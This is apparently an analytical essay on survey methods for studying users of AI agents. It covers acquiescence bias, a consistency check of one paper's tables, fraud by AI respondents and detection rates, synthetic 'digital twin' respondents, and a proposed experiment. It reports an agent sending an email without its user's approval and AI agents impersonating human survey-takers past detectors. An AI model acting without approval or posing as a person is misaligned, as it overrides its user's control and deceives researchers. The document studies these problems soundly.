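18% of respondents said yes to at least one of four trap questions about things they almost certainly hadn't done. Removing these respondents cut the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 1%. An automated screening service flagged nearly half the sample, so the true number of insincere respondents is unknown. Still, a poll on a rare behaviour deserves more confidence if the pollster describes screening of this kind.

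Honest respondents can also have a mild tendency to agree. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of the variation in each of Du's scores and is unrelated to people's real attitudes. Each published correlation would then be nine-tenths of the real one plus 0.1, and the real ones would be

- (0.72 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.69 between liking and intention
- (−0.44 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = −0.60 between distrust and intention.

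The tenth is invented, but even so mild a tendency would hide a good part of the link with distrust.

Researchers can reduce the problem by wording some statements in the opposite direction, as in the group-chat experiment's trust scale. They can also ask about worries and intentions in separate sittings, or measure the outcome from usage records. To detect the problem, they can include a question on an unrelated subject, such as taste in music. If the answers to that question correlate with all the others, answering style is a likely cause.

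To check for shared-method bias, many papers report only a test of whether a single factor explains most of the variation in all the answers. That test is weak because an answering style can distort the results without explaining most of the variation. Du reports no check for this bias. The paper does show that the statements for each attitude have more in common with one another than with those for other attitudes, but this can't reveal an answering style that affects all 27 statements.

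### A consistency check on Du's tables

Du's correlations and path coefficients come from the same answers, so a reader can compare them. The correlation is 0.72 between liking (Du's "attitude") and intention, −0.44 between distrust and intention, and −0.41 between liking and distrust. A simple regression that predicts intention from liking and distrust would give these coefficients:

- liking: (0.72 − (−0.44) × (−0.41)) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) = 0.540 ÷ 0.832 ≈ 0.65
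- distrust: (−0.44 − 0.72 × (−0.41)) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) = −0.145 ÷ 0.832 ≈ −0.17

Du's published coefficients are 0.49 for liking and −0.22 for distrust. The two figures for distrust differ by less than the published standard error of 0.07. The gap for liking is larger, and 0.65 is just outside the 95% interval around Du's coefficient (0.35 to 0.63).

The calculation also works in the other direction. With Du's coefficients and the −0.41 between liking and distrust, the correlation between liking and intention should be about

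0.49 + (−0.22) × (−0.41) ≈ 0.58,

but Du's table gives 0.72.

A full structural model need not match a simple regression exactly, because it estimates every loading and link together. Its coefficients must also fit the answers about the six beliefs, which in the model affect intention only through liking and distrust. The mismatch makes the size of the path from liking to intention uncertain, but it doesn't prove that Du made a mistake or show which figure is closer to the truth.

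### Answers written by AI

An agent that fills in web forms can also fill in a questionnaire. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an autonomous AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others overstate the danger and mix up distinct risks. One coauthor of the reply works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

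Westwood's test shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens, and estimates of the frequency differ widely. In a Prolific-funded study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The lead researcher thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports a much higher average of 30.55% for studies conducted after 2022.

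Both results depend on the accuracy of their detectors. Prolific's detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. But with no errors in 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 124 ≈ 2.4%, so false alarms alone could explain the figure of under 1%. The detector could also miss AI systems unlike the five in the test, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. In the other study, the four AI models used as detectors flagged different shares of answers from before 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI tools. At least some of those flags must be false alarms.

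Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily spot simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Those agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining such traces improved detection by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

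A reader can work out how much fake answers could matter. If 50% of respondents say yes and 1% of the responses are fake, the figure for real people lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. If 16% are fake, the limits are

(50 − 16) ÷ 84 ≈ 40% and 50 ÷ 84 ≈ 60%.

Surveys of agent users are particularly vulnerable to automated responses because every respondent has used a tool that could answer for them. Du posted the questionnaire link in online communities about AI tools. Nothing indicates that OpenClaw filled in any of the questionnaires, but the published results aren't enough to rule it out.

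*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends that researchers record keystrokes, ask respondents directly about AI use and add open-ended questions as attention checks. In its experiments, agents that control a browser often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Someone cheating for money would presumably instruct the agent to answer without admitting that it is AI.

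Fake respondents have much less to gain from random-sample panels. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and fake respondents calculates that five automated accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, and can't open a second account.

### AI models in place of respondents

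Some companies ask a language model what people would say instead of surveying them. They often build "digital twins", each with the profile of a real or typical person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that such simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins also exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

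Simulated respondents seem to be least accurate on new subjects. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Whether an agent may send messages unsupervised is that less familiar kind of question. The researchers published this through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits from the conclusion.

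Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come from sampling alone, it would have fallen by a factor of √10, to about 2.2 points.

Flemings and Annavaram tested whether language models could simulate people's answers about agent permissions, using the US survey in which people decided what a future assistant could share. Given each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, matched 42.7% of the answers. Random guessing among the four options would match 25%, and always choosing the most common answer to each question matched 54.0%. Across all five surveys in PrivacySim, choosing the most common answer matched 48.8%, which was also higher than the best model's score.

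The comparison somewhat favors the most common answer, because finding it requires the real answers, and the model was given none. But it shows that a description of someone's attitudes was less useful for predicting their answers than knowing what other people had chosen. The models also did worst on people with a lot of AI experience and little stated concern about privacy, matching 36.5% of their answers on average. Many early users of agents probably belong to this group. Simulation may still help researchers try out a questionnaire, but it can't replace asking people what they would let an agent do.

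### A study that separates irreversible from visible actions

Some questions need a new experiment, such as whether the students objected to OpenClaw's unapproved email because they couldn't unsend it or because a professor would see it.

Four versions of one task could separate the two reasons. An agent books a room for a student and writes a line about the purpose of the meeting, such as "help with failed statistics exam". In every version it does this without asking and writes the same line. Only the booking rules differ:

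| | Student can cancel and erase the booking | Booking is final |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student sees the line | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| The whole course sees the line | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one version. Afterwards, participants rate how well the agent did, how much they wanted it to ask first, and how much they regret handing over the task. They also say whether they believed they could undo the booking. That question matters because some people in version 3 may regard the booking as irreversible too, since classmates would still remember what they had read after a cancellation.

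The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63 people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. An experiment with four versions needs 252 people, over twelve times as many as the OpenClaw study had. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the experiment could reliably detect a half-point gap between two versions on a five-point scale.

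Irreversibility may matter more when other people are watching. Suppose the wish for approval averages 2.5 in version 1, 2.9 in version 2, 3.6 in version 3 and 4.6 in version 4. Making the booking final then adds 0.4 points in private (version 1 to 2) and 1.0 in public (version 3 to 4). The difference between those effects, 0.6 points, is harder to measure than either effect alone because it combines chance errors from four groups instead of two. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 126 people per version, or 504 in all.

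The ratings would still come from one questionnaire, so participants could keep the agent for eight weeks and agree to let the researchers record how they use it. The records would show who still uses it each week, which accounts they connect and whether they let it act without approval. One awkward booking may be too minor to change how people use the agent, but the researchers could check whether those who expressed most regret used it less or kept using it with tighter limits. People who stop using the agent should stay in the analysis and be counted as having stopped, because leaving them out would again produce a sample of enthusiasts.
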